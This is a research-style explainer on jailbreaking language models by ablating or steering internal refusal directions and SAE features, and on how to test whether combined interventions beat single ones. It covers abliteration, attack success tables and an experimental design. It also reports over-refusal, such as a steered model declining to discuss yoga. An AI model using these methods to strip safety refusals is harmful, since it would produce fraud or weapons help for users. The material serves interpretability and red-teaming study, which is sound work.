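# Jailbreaks that combine several internal features or concepts to bypass refusal

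## How refusal is found and removed inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Researchers call this behaviour refusal. A jailbreak is a way to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Most jailbreaks rely on the wording of the prompt, but some leave the prompt unchanged and alter numbers inside the model while it runs. Work published in 2024 showed that changing one internal signal can stop many models from refusing, and researchers have since asked whether changing several signals together has a greater effect.

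### Refusal training, jailbreaks and access

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text (pretraining), which gives it most of its knowledge. They then fine-tune it on conversations so that it answers ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones, usually in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, point out that even after this training, models still answer some plainly worded harmful requests and also refuse harmless requests that merely sound bad, which researchers call over-refusal.

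Zhao and colleagues study three types of prompt jailbreak: strings of characters, found by automated search, that are added to the end of a request; rewordings meant to persuade the model; and ready-made templates that wrap around the request. Anyone who can type into a chat window can try these. Changing a model's internals requires white-box access, which means having the weights (the numbers set by training) and running the model oneself, so that one can read and overwrite any intermediate value. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma publish the weights, so anyone can have white-box access to those models, while the companies behind closed models keep that access to themselves.

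White-box attackers could already remove refusal before this research by fine-tuning a model on a batch of harmful examples, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Their own method is simpler, and they put its cost at under $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters, but they argue that it does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. The method is of scientific interest for what it reveals about how refusal works.

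### Activations and directions

A model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a running vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running vector is the residual stream. If x is its value at one token on entry to a layer, the layer updates it in two steps:

x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors at earlier tokens)

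x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attn, the attention step, brings in information from earlier in the text. MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time. Because each layer only adds to the vector, what it writes stays available to later layers unless a later addition cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for each possible next token. The intermediate values a prompt produces are the model's activations.

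Many researchers assume that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that how strongly a concept is present at a token depends on how far the vector extends along the concept's direction. This has held up for sentiment, truth, topic and many other concepts, but not for all of them. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which the days of the week lie around a circle.

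Before looking for directions, Arditi and colleagues tried to trace the individual components that produce refusal, but got only a rough outline, as they describe in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the blog post that previewed their paper. They then tried a much cruder idea, that many different harmful requests might produce one common signal somewhere in the middle of the network, and that the model refuses whenever this signal is present. If so, erasing the signal should prevent refusal, and injecting it should cause refusal.

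To find the signal they used a standard technique, the difference in means. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction, where the chat format closes the user's turn and opens the model's. Then they averaged each group and subtracted:

d = (mean of x over harmful prompts) − (mean of x over harmless prompts)

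r = d / ‖d‖

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d, so r is a direction of length 1. Each combination of layer and token position gives one candidate direction. The team chose the candidate whose removal lowered refusal most on a separate set of prompts, provided that adding it caused refusal and that removing it hardly changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. They also excluded the last layers, because a direction there might represent little more than the opening word of "I cannot", and removing it would block the phrase without affecting whatever led up to it.

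The "refusal direction" r may not represent refusal itself. In the prompts used to compute it, the model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so the subtraction cannot separate harm from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the name describes what the direction does, and that r might represent "harm", "danger", or something without a simple name.

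### Removing and adding a direction

Two interventions recur throughout this literature. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, write them compactly. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along r:

x' = x − (x·r)r

Steering adds a chosen amount of r, where the number α sets the strength:

x' = x + αr

Multiplying the matching entries of x and r and adding up the results gives the dot product, x·r. Because r has length 1, x·r is how far x extends along r.

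Suppose the stream has two numbers instead of thousands, and the harmful prompts average (7, 9) and the harmless ones (1, 1). Then d is (6, 8), its length is 10, and r is (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request arrives with activation x = (10, 5). Its reading along r is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10. Ablation therefore subtracts 10r, which is (6, 8), and leaves x' = (4, −3). The reading is now 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. Ablation doesn't change the part of x at right angles to r, which ideally holds the topic of the request, its language and everything else the model needs for a competent answer.

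Steering can also push a request toward refusal. A harmless request with activation (2, 1) has a reading of 2. Adding 10r moves it to (8, 9), with a reading of 12, close to the harmful average of 11.4. A negative α would push a harmful request away from refusal by the same fixed amount whatever its starting reading, whereas ablation subtracts the exact amount needed to bring the reading to zero. Ablation therefore also slightly lowers the readings of harmless prompts, which average 1.4 in this example.

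Experimenters ablate at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back into the stream. They usually steer at only one layer. Arditi and colleagues prove that ablation is exactly equivalent to editing the weights of every part of the network that writes to the residual stream so that it can no longer write along r. This edit is permanent. The weight-editing version spread widely. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later commented under the blog post that he had counted about 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, with "abliterated" in their names, a term that comes from an adaptation of the technique.

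### Features and sparse autoencoders

For a difference in means, somebody has to name the concept in advance and collect prompts for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

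z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

The first line encodes an activation h into a code z, which has many more entries than h. The second decodes z into a reconstruction ĥ. The functions f and g are simple and apply entry by entry. Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b so that ĥ closely matches h while most entries of z are zero for any one activation. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction in the residual stream, and researchers infer what it represents from the texts that activate it most. In this field, "feature" usually means one such latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, reported that these features were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods.

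To ablate a feature, Joad and colleagues encode the activation, set the chosen latents to zero, decode, and let the model continue from the result. The decoded activation ĥ only approximates the original h, so swapping it in disturbs the model somewhat even when no latents are zeroed, and a fair test has to allow for that. An SAE can also supply a direction for steering. Joad and colleagues average the directions of ten refusal-related latents and compare the effect with that of ten random latents.

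### Scoring an attack

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that the model ends up answering. A simple way to score replies is to search them for stock refusal phrases, but this can count harmless replies as successes and harmful ones as refusals. Arditi and colleagues give the example of an altered Llama 3 70B that agreed to supply proof that the Earth is flat, then explained that it is round. That reply contains no refusal, but nothing harmful either. Another altered model opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user wanted.

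Most recent work therefore gives each reply to a judge, usually another language model trained to classify answers. Piras and colleagues use the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful test requests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, use a judge called StrongREJECT on requests from a different collection, JailbreakBench. Because the judges and requests differ, ASRs from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

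The test sets are small as well. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, and the usual HarmBench selection has 159. With 100 requests, an ASR of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the difference between an intervention that scores 78% and one that scores 82% may well be due to chance.

### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. With r ablated, refusal rates fell sharply and the models produced answers that a judge marked as unsafe. Adding d to the activations of harmless requests raised refusal rates. For example, Gemma 7B declined to describe the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Both results match the predictions of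 the common-signal idea, and they are good evidence that the direction helps to cause refusal and does not merely accompany it.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) tests whether ablating random directions damages a model enough to stop it refusing. Ablating up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged. On the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B, random ablation raised the attack success rate from 0.22 to 0.45, so in very small models part of the effect of ablating refusal directions could come from general damage to the model.

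Arditi and colleagues also report ASR on HarmBench for six of their models. They ran the altered models with and without the default system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before the conversation.

| Model | Unaltered model, ASR (%) | Direction removed, default system prompt (%) | Direction removed, no system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
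| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

An attacker with white-box access can leave out the system prompt, so the right-hand column is the better guide to what such an attacker could achieve. The middle column is harder to reconcile with the single-direction account, and the content of the system prompts does not seem to fully explain it. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but when the team gave Llama 2's prompt to the altered Qwen models, ASR fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B. They then ran the altered Llama 2 7B under twelve different system prompts. Its ASR averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, compared with 76.7% and 5.9 points for Qwen 7B. A comparison of several directions against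 one on Llama 2 therefore has to hold the system prompt fixed to be informative.

The side effects were mostly small. On tests of general knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, the altered models lost less than 1% on average. Qwen 7B was an exception, falling from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Yi 34B lost more than a point on two other tests. TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, was the only test on which every model got worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some loss there is unsurprising, because the questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. But Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the TruthfulQA loss by 40% on average by searching for a refusal direction with an explicit penalty for changing the answers to harmless prompts. Some of the loss therefore evidently came from choosing the direction by difference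 in means.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, offers an explanation for why refusal can be removed so cleanly. He studied OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released copies from many stages of its training, and compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The directions that encode moral content had almost reached their final pretraining form by the end of pretraining, with a cosine of 0.999, and later training rotated them once. The refusal direction of the finished model had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest precursor in the pretrained model. On this account, later training adds refusal as a thin control on top of an understanding that formed much earlier. Ablating the refusal direction took OLMo-3's refusal rate from 0.25 to zero and left its score on moral judgements nearly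 unchanged (0.73 against 0.75). However, the model refused only a quarter of the test requests to begin with, so it is not the hardest case.

Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof and warned that the finding might not extend to untested models, particularly larger and proprietary ones. Later work found open models on which removing one direction does little to stop refusals. On one of these, Llama 3 8B, Piras and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 15%.

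### Three kinds of combination

If changing one direction is not enough to remove refusal, researchers can change several in the same run, which is called a joint intervention. These experiments differ in what they combine, and separate tests are needed to determine whether a combination has a larger effect than expected from the individual changes.

Some experiments remove several refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues find these directions by optimisation, while Piras and colleagues divide the harmful prompts into regions and compute a direction for each. Directions found in these ways often overlap, so ablating one also changes the reading along another. In the two-number example, let a second direction be s = (1, 0). The harmful request (10, 5) has a reading of 10 along s. Ablating r alone moves the request to (4, −3), which reduces its reading along s to 4. Ablating s afterwards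 removes only that remaining 4.

Zhao and colleagues find that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B represent whether a request is harmful mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, and whether to refuse it mainly at the end of the chat formatting that follows. Steering along the harmfulness direction led the models to classify harmless requests as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that classification. An attack could in principle weaken the recognition of harm, the refusal that normally follows, or both.

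Researchers can also combine directions for several ordinary traits or behaviours that seem unrelated to refusal, and test whether refusal weakens as a side effect. Even one such direction can have a large effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered models towards or away from various behaviours while running standard jailbreak prompts against them. Depending on the behaviour, the attack success rate rose by up to 57% or fell by up to 50%. They attribute this to overlap between the steering directions and the directions for refusal. Overlap may not fully explain the effect, since *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites evidence that removing the refusal component from a steering direction does not fully restore a model's safety.

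## How to test whether a combination does more than its parts

Two interventions that each weaken refusal will usually weaken it further when applied together, so a combination that beats either one alone is weak evidence that they interact. Stronger evidence comes from predicting what the pair would do if each part had only its usual effect, then comparing the actual result fairly with that prediction. Earlier studies that added steering directions together lacked this test. According to *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), some of them report that the directions interfere with one another, others report mild success, and none isolates the cause.

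### The four conditions

The basic design runs one model on the same harmful requests four times: with no intervention, with A alone, with B alone, and with A and B together. A and B might be the ablation of two directions, or steering along two directions. If p is the share of requests that the model answers (its compliance), the four runs give p₀, p_A, p_B and p_AB, and they combine into one number:

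interaction contrast = p_AB − p_A − p_B + p₀

Epidemiologists use this contrast to study two risk factors for a disease, as *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains. The contrast is zero, and the effects are additive, when A adds the same amount whether or not B is present. A positive contrast indicates synergy on this scale, and a negative one indicates antagonism. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, extend the idea by fitting a term for every pair in a larger set of features.

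When two directions overlap, the joint condition needs some care, because ablating one and then the other does not remove both. In the two-number example used earlier, ablating r and then s leaves the request at (0, −3). That point has a reading of −2.4 along r, so the second ablation has partly undone the first. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by removing everything in the space that the directions span:

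x' = (I − P)x

Here P is the matrix that projects x onto that space. Ablating a single direction is the simplest case. In the example, r and s span the whole plane, so joint ablation leaves (0, 0). A real activation has thousands of dimensions, and joint ablation leaves nearly all of them intact.

### One result, three predictions

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 2% of harmful requests with no intervention, 20% with intervention A alone, 15% with B alone and 60% with both. There are at least three reasonable ways to predict the joint result.

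The simplest method is to add the gains from each part. A adds 18 points to the 2% baseline and B adds 13, so the pair should reach 2 + 18 + 13 = 33%.

Pharmacologists often instead use independent action, also known as Bliss independence, which treats A and B as separate chances to get past a refusal, so B can only work on the requests that A leaves refused. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* expresses each effect as a fraction of the untreated control and multiplies the fractions. Refusal falls from 98% to 80% under A, which is 0.816 of its starting level, and to 85% under B, which is 0.867. The pair should therefore leave 98% × 0.816 × 0.867 = 69% of requests refused and 31% answered.

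The third method adds gains in log-odds, where the log-odds of an answer are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A raises the log-odds from −3.89 to −1.39, a gain of 2.51, and B raises them by 2.16. Adding both gains to the baseline gives 0.77, which converts back to 68%.

The observed 60% is thus far above the first two predictions and somewhat below the third. The table adds three other invented patterns.

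| Pattern | Neither | A | B | Both | Adding gains | Independent action | Adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2% | 20% | 15% | 60% | 33% | 31% | 68% |
| Redundant components | 2% | 4% | 3% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Same component twice | 2% | 60% | 60% | 62% | 118% | 84% | 99% |
| Ceiling | 2% | 90% | 15% | 95% | 103% | 91% | 99% |

The clearest case of a combination doing more than its parts is redundancy, where either of two components can sustain refusal by itself. Removing one changes little, but removing both changes a great deal, so their joint removal shows strong synergy on every scale. If interventions A and B instead remove the same component, their joint effect falls below every prediction, because the second intervention has almost nothing left to remove.

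### Choosing the scale in advance

The worked example is harder to interpret because a simple threshold could produce it. Suppose the model adds up evidence for refusing into one score, and the log-odds of compliance rise linearly as this score falls. A and B each lower the score by a fixed amount, whether or not the other is applied. Applying A then raises compliance by 18 points, from 2% to 20%, and applying B on top of A raises it by another 48 points, to 68%. The second gain is larger only because a given change in the score shifts compliance by more percentage points near 50% than near 0%. A researcher who looked only at percentage points would report synergy even though the two effects on the score simply add.

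Percentage points are the right scale for measuring how many more harmful requests a model will answer. For questions about mechanism, log-odds are the better default because they allow for this threshold effect. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, draws a similar distinction between additive scales for public health and multiplicative scales for causes that act in successive stages. It also warns that changing the scale can reverse the direction of an interaction.

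Researchers should name their scale before they see the results. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on an additive scale, a multiplicative scale or both, so anyone who chooses the scale afterwards can find some interaction. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, see this problem in drug research, where scientists have tended to favour whichever model predicts the smaller joint effect, which makes synergy easier to claim. Researchers at a 1992 meeting in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed that anyone who claims synergy should at least name the model behind the claim. Tang and colleagues go further and reserve "strong synergy" for combinations that exceed the predictions of both main models.

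Differences in refusal rate that are equal in percentage points can be very different in log-odds. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares Gemma models with refusal rates of 26.6% and 0.6%. The difference is 26.0 percentage points, or 4.07 in log-odds, the largest log-odds effect in the paper's main study. A drop from 63% to 37% is also 26 points but only 1.06 in log-odds.

Log-odds are also hard to estimate when the model almost never answers. In the worked example, with 100 requests per condition and the four runs treated as independent samples, the contrast is 27 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 42. The log-odds interaction is −0.37, with an interval of about −2.0 to +1.3. Almost three quarters of the uncertainty in the log-odds interaction comes from the baseline, where the model answered only two requests. If it had answered four, the log-odds prediction would have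 been 51% instead of 68%, and the observed 60% would have counted as synergy on all three scales.

### Matching the strength of the intervention

A pair of interventions usually changes the activations more than either does alone, and the extra effect may come from the larger change. Tang and colleagues illustrate this problem with a sham experiment that "combines" a drug with itself. Two doses of one drug cannot be synergistic, but they can look synergistic when tested by adding gains or by independent action. If the log-odds in the worked example rise linearly with strength, doubling A alone would give 75% compliance, more than the 60% from A and B together.

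Joad and colleagues found that steering along geometrically distinct refusal directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Adding a second direction could therefore have the same effect as steering more strongly along the first.

The Loewe model, the main alternative to independent action in pharmacology, passes the sham test by design. Let a and b be the strengths of A and B in the pair, and let D_A and D_B be the strengths at which each one alone would reach the same compliance as the pair. The effects are additive if

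a/D_A + b/D_B = 1

and synergistic if the sum is below 1. Suppose the pair reaches 60% with A at strength 5 and B at strength 4, while A alone would need strength 10 and B alone strength 8. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so there is no synergy. To use this test, researchers have to measure each intervention at several strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) does this for single SAE features. It counts a feature as effective only when refusal shifts by at least 10 points, since changes of 3 to 4 points arose merely from rephrasing the prompts.

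Combinations with the same coefficients can differ in total strength. *ORBIT* (2026) measured the angles between steering directions for different tones of writing and found cosines from −0.45 (concise and expert) to 0.46 (casual and empathetic). Adding one unit of each direction gives a vector of length 1.05 in the first case and 1.71 in the second. The directions in its data also differ in length, so the longest can dominate the sum.

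Full ablation removes a direction completely, so its strength can't be adjusted and repeating it has no further effect. A researcher can still record how far each intervention moves the activations and compare the pair of ablations with partial ablations or steering of the same size.

### Search effort, random controls and ceilings

Researchers often try many candidate features and report the best. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so a search over pairs has more chances to find a lucky result. Suppose every feature and every pair has a true success rate of 20%, and each is tested independently on 100 requests. The best single feature will then appear to score about 27% and the best pair about 31%. The search over single features therefore needs as many tries as the search over pairs. One of the comparison methods in *CRaFT* (2026) includes a small search over single features. It picks the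 SAE feature whose ablation most reduces refusal on prompts set aside for that choice.

The final comparison also needs requests that were not used to find directions, choose features or set strengths. Combinations that scored well by luck fall back towards their true success rates on these new requests. Near-duplicate requests can defeat this precaution. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in AdvBench, a widely used collection. A random split would put some of these in the tuning set and some in the test set.

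Every condition should also get the same number of replies per request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a comparison in which one method counted as successful if any of 392 replies was harmful, while its rival had only one attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. When they sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unaltered requests, the success rate on Llama 2 7B was 83%, although they say many of those requests were not really harmful.

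Random controls test whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. *REINS* (2026) includes a control that zeroes randomly chosen SAE features, matching the number used by the method under test. Matching the number is not always enough. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space holds on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so ablating two of them barely changes the model. A random SAE feature may already be inactive, in which case zeroing it changes nothing. A fairer control also matches the size of the disturbance.

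Ceiling effects can hide an interaction. If A alone reaches 90%, B can add at most 10 points. In the table's last row, the same 95% is above one prediction and below the other two. Weakening the interventions until each one alone reaches perhaps 20% to 40% leaves room for the pair to score above or below the prediction.

### From non-refusal to a useful answer

So far, compliance has meant that the model answered. In practice many experiments record only that it did not refuse. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still relies on a search for stock refusal phrases. Souly and colleagues checked this method against human raters on 1,361 replies, scored from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). Phrase matching overestimated the score by 0.48 on average. StrongREJECT, their replacement, asks a judge model for three ratings:

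score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The "refused" rating is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1. A willing but useless reply scores close to zero. The average error relative to the human raters was 0.01.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even wider gap between scoring methods for attacks that translate requests into less common languages. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge following the StrongREJECT criteria gave 2.7%. Of the 50 replies they examined, 31 only translated the request back into English. Internal interventions can also produce replies that neither refuse nor help. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), ablating one set of refusal components in Gemma 2 9B cut outright refusals from 65% to 40% on one group of prompts, but raised deflections, where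 the model changes the subject without refusing, from 35% to 50%.

Even a good judge can create a false interaction if it makes more mistakes in one condition than in another. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one scores 60% and the other 46%. Joint steering is at particular risk, because adding several directions can compound the disturbance and make the output incoherent, as *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes. If the judge mistakes garbled text for compliance, the pair will look synergistic. People should therefore check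 a sample of replies from every condition. Collapsed replies should count as failures, since dropping them would flatter whichever intervention did the most damage.

A coherent answer may still be worse than the model could have given. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss without any dangerous content. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

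tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

The second term counts only questions that the jailbroken model answers, which separates the quality of its answers from its willingness to give them. On Llama 3.1 70B, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request had a tax of 91% on school mathematics, enough to cut accuracy from 94% to about 8%. Some other attacks had almost no tax. The tax had no clear relation to the success rate, so neither can be used to estimate the other.

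*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbreaks reduce performance less in stronger models. Across 28 prompt jailbreaks, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks hid the request in a cipher, and much of the difference came from the stronger models' ability to decode it. Editing activations involves no cipher, so these figures are weak evidence about how much joint interventions reduce performance. That loss has to be measured directly, in all four conditions, because the damage from A and B together may also exceed the sum of the damage from each alone.

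### Measuring refusal without harmful text

Much of this work doesn't require the model to write anything harmful. A researcher can estimate how likely the model is to refuse before it produces its first word, by adding up the probabilities of its usual refusal openings and converting the total to log-odds. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a similar proxy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Removing the refusal direction lowered the proxy on open-ended questions that the model mostly refused, but hardly changed the probability of the correct letter in multiple-choice versions, which helps to rule out general damage to the model.

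This measure also solves the baseline problem in the worked example. Yes-or-no results from a model that answers 2 requests in 100 give almost no information about its log-odds, whereas the refusal probability gives a graded value for every request. That is enough to test for interaction, plot the effect of strength, run random controls, and check whether harmless prompts are affected. But the measure doesn't cover what follows the opening, and a model may apologize and then answer, or begin agreeably and then deflect. Researchers can check the proxy against full replies, and measure answer quality, by using harmless questions that a model has learned to refuse, as in the jailbreak tax experiments.

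### A complete design

A full test could examine the hypothesis that two named directions together support refusal in a way that neither does alone. If so, ablating both should lower the log-odds of refusal by more than the sum of their separate effects. The test would use models of about 1, 8, 30 and 70 billion parameters from one family, and at least two sizes from another, because random ablation alone can weaken refusal in the smallest models. Researchers would divide the requests by topic into three sets: one for finding the directions, one for choosing among candidates and setting strengths, and one for the final test. At the rates in the worked example, detecting a contrast of 10 percentage points with 80% power takes about 430 test requests.

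| Condition | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| No intervention | The model answers some requests anyway |
| A alone, B alone | The separate effects account for the result |
| A and B together | The joint effect |
| A alone and B alone, with as large a total change as the pair | The pair is only a larger dose |
| Many random pairs, matched for size | Any disturbance would do the same |
| The best single direction from an equally long search | The pair won through extra searching |

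The main measure would be the probability of refusal on harmful and harmless requests. Accuracy on harmless questions that the model has learned to refuse would show any loss in answer quality, and ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning would show wider damage. Only a final, restricted stage would generate replies to harmful requests, with one reply per request. StrongREJECT would score these replies, and people would check its scores in every condition.

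The analysis would fit one equation to the four main conditions in each model:

log-odds of not refusing = b₀ + b_A·A + b_B·B + b_AB·A·B + u

A and B are each 1 when that intervention is on and 0 when it is off, u accounts for some requests being harder than others, and b_AB is the interaction. Before starting, the researchers would publish the smallest b_AB that matters, for example 0.5, which would raise a predicted 50% to 62%. They would also report plain percentages, because a pair with no interaction could still remove more refusal than anything else in the study.

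The hypothesis would fail if the 95% interval for b_AB lay entirely below 0.5 in most of the models. Even with a large b_AB, it would still fail if a stronger dose of A alone, or random pairs of the same size, lowered refusal just as much. If the interaction appeared only in the 1-billion-parameter model, or only alongside a sharp drop in accuracy, damage to the model would be the more likely explanation.

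## Independent refusal directions, and the argument that they act as one control

Refusal directions often overlap, so testing several together first requires finding ones that act on different parts of the mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions that leave one another unchanged, then removed several of them together. Joad and colleagues compared directions for different kinds of refusal and concluded that steering along any of them acts as a single control.

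### Finding directions by optimisation

A difference in means takes whatever direction separates two sets of prompts, and the researcher checks afterwards what it does. The method of Wollschläger and colleagues starts from the effects they want. It begins with a random direction r and adjusts it in small steps, leaving the model's weights alone, to reduce a loss with three parts:

loss = λ₁ L_ablate + λ₂ L_add + λ₃ L_retain

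L_ablate is high if ablating r leaves the model unlikely to give a prepared answer to a harmful prompt. L_add is high if adding r to a harmless prompt doesn't produce a refusal. L_retain measures how much ablating r changes the model's output on harmless prompts. The λs set the weight of each term.

The prepared answers come from the same model with its difference-in-means direction ablated. Every search therefore looks for a direction that reproduces the effect of that standard one, and the team acknowledges that using the same targets may limit how distinct the resulting directions can be.

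The experiments covered seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A single optimised direction removed about as much refusal as the standard one. On JailbreakBench, ablating the optimised direction gave an attack success rate of 79.9% on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 78.6% for the standard direction. On Qwen2.5 14B, the rates were 75.7% and 76.2%. Optimisation helped more when the attack subtracted a fixed amount of the direction. It raised that attack's success rate on Qwen2.5 14B from 66.6% to 75.6%.

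They also got 79.7% by ablating the standard direction from Llama 3 8B, where Piras and colleagues measured only 15%. The two teams used different requests and judges, and probably different prompts to compute the direction. Because the gap is so wide, a poor result for one direction may reflect how researchers estimated or scored it more than how the model represents refusal.

### Cones of refusal directions

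The same method can search for a whole region of directions. Let b₁ to b_N be unit vectors at right angles to one another. They span the cone

C = {λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0}

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter-plane between b₁ and b₂. The cone excludes negative amounts of any vector because they could reduce refusal while the other vectors increase it. The search applies the loss to the b vectors and to random directions between them, so that every direction in the cone should affect refusal.

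To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions became less effective at removing refusal as the cone's dimension grew. The decline was faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models, and it was marked at five dimensions in Gemma 2 2B. They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions, since activations have 5,120 entries in Qwen2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version. Causing refusal was easier than removing it, and nearly all directions could cause it even in the larger cones.

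A cone of refusal directions is weak evidence for several separate mechanisms. If ablating direction b₁ alone stops a refusal, and ablating b₂ alone also stops it, neither can be a backup for the other, because a backup would have kept the refusal going. The two may instead be parts of one mechanism that fails when either is removed.

Another experiment on Gemma 2 2B comes closer to showing a difference between directions. The team drew several directions from its four-dimensional cone, tried each on every prompt and kept the most effective one for each prompt. They compared this with randomly sampling the same number of replies using a single optimised direction. With few attempts the cone did better, which suggests that the model answers some prompts only when the right direction is removed. With many attempts, chance variation in the replies mattered more than the choice of direction.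 Each attempt removed only one direction, not a combination.

### Why right angles are not enough

It is tempting to treat two directions at right angles as independent. If r·s = 0, ablating s leaves the reading along r unchanged:

(x − (x·s)s)·r = x·r

If directions s and r are orthogonal, ablating s leaves the reading along r unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute new values from the altered activation. Suppose a harmful request has a reading of 5 along s and 4 along r, and a later layer adds to r the amount by which the s reading exceeds 2. The r reading rises to 7. If an experimenter ablates s first, the later layer adds nothing and r stays at 4, which is 3 lower than it would have been without the ablation.

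Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They optimised a refusal direction at right angles to the standard one. On 128 harmful prompts, ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which steering towards a compliant persona suppresses refusal. The persona and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, whereas two directions that simply cancelled out would have one near −1.

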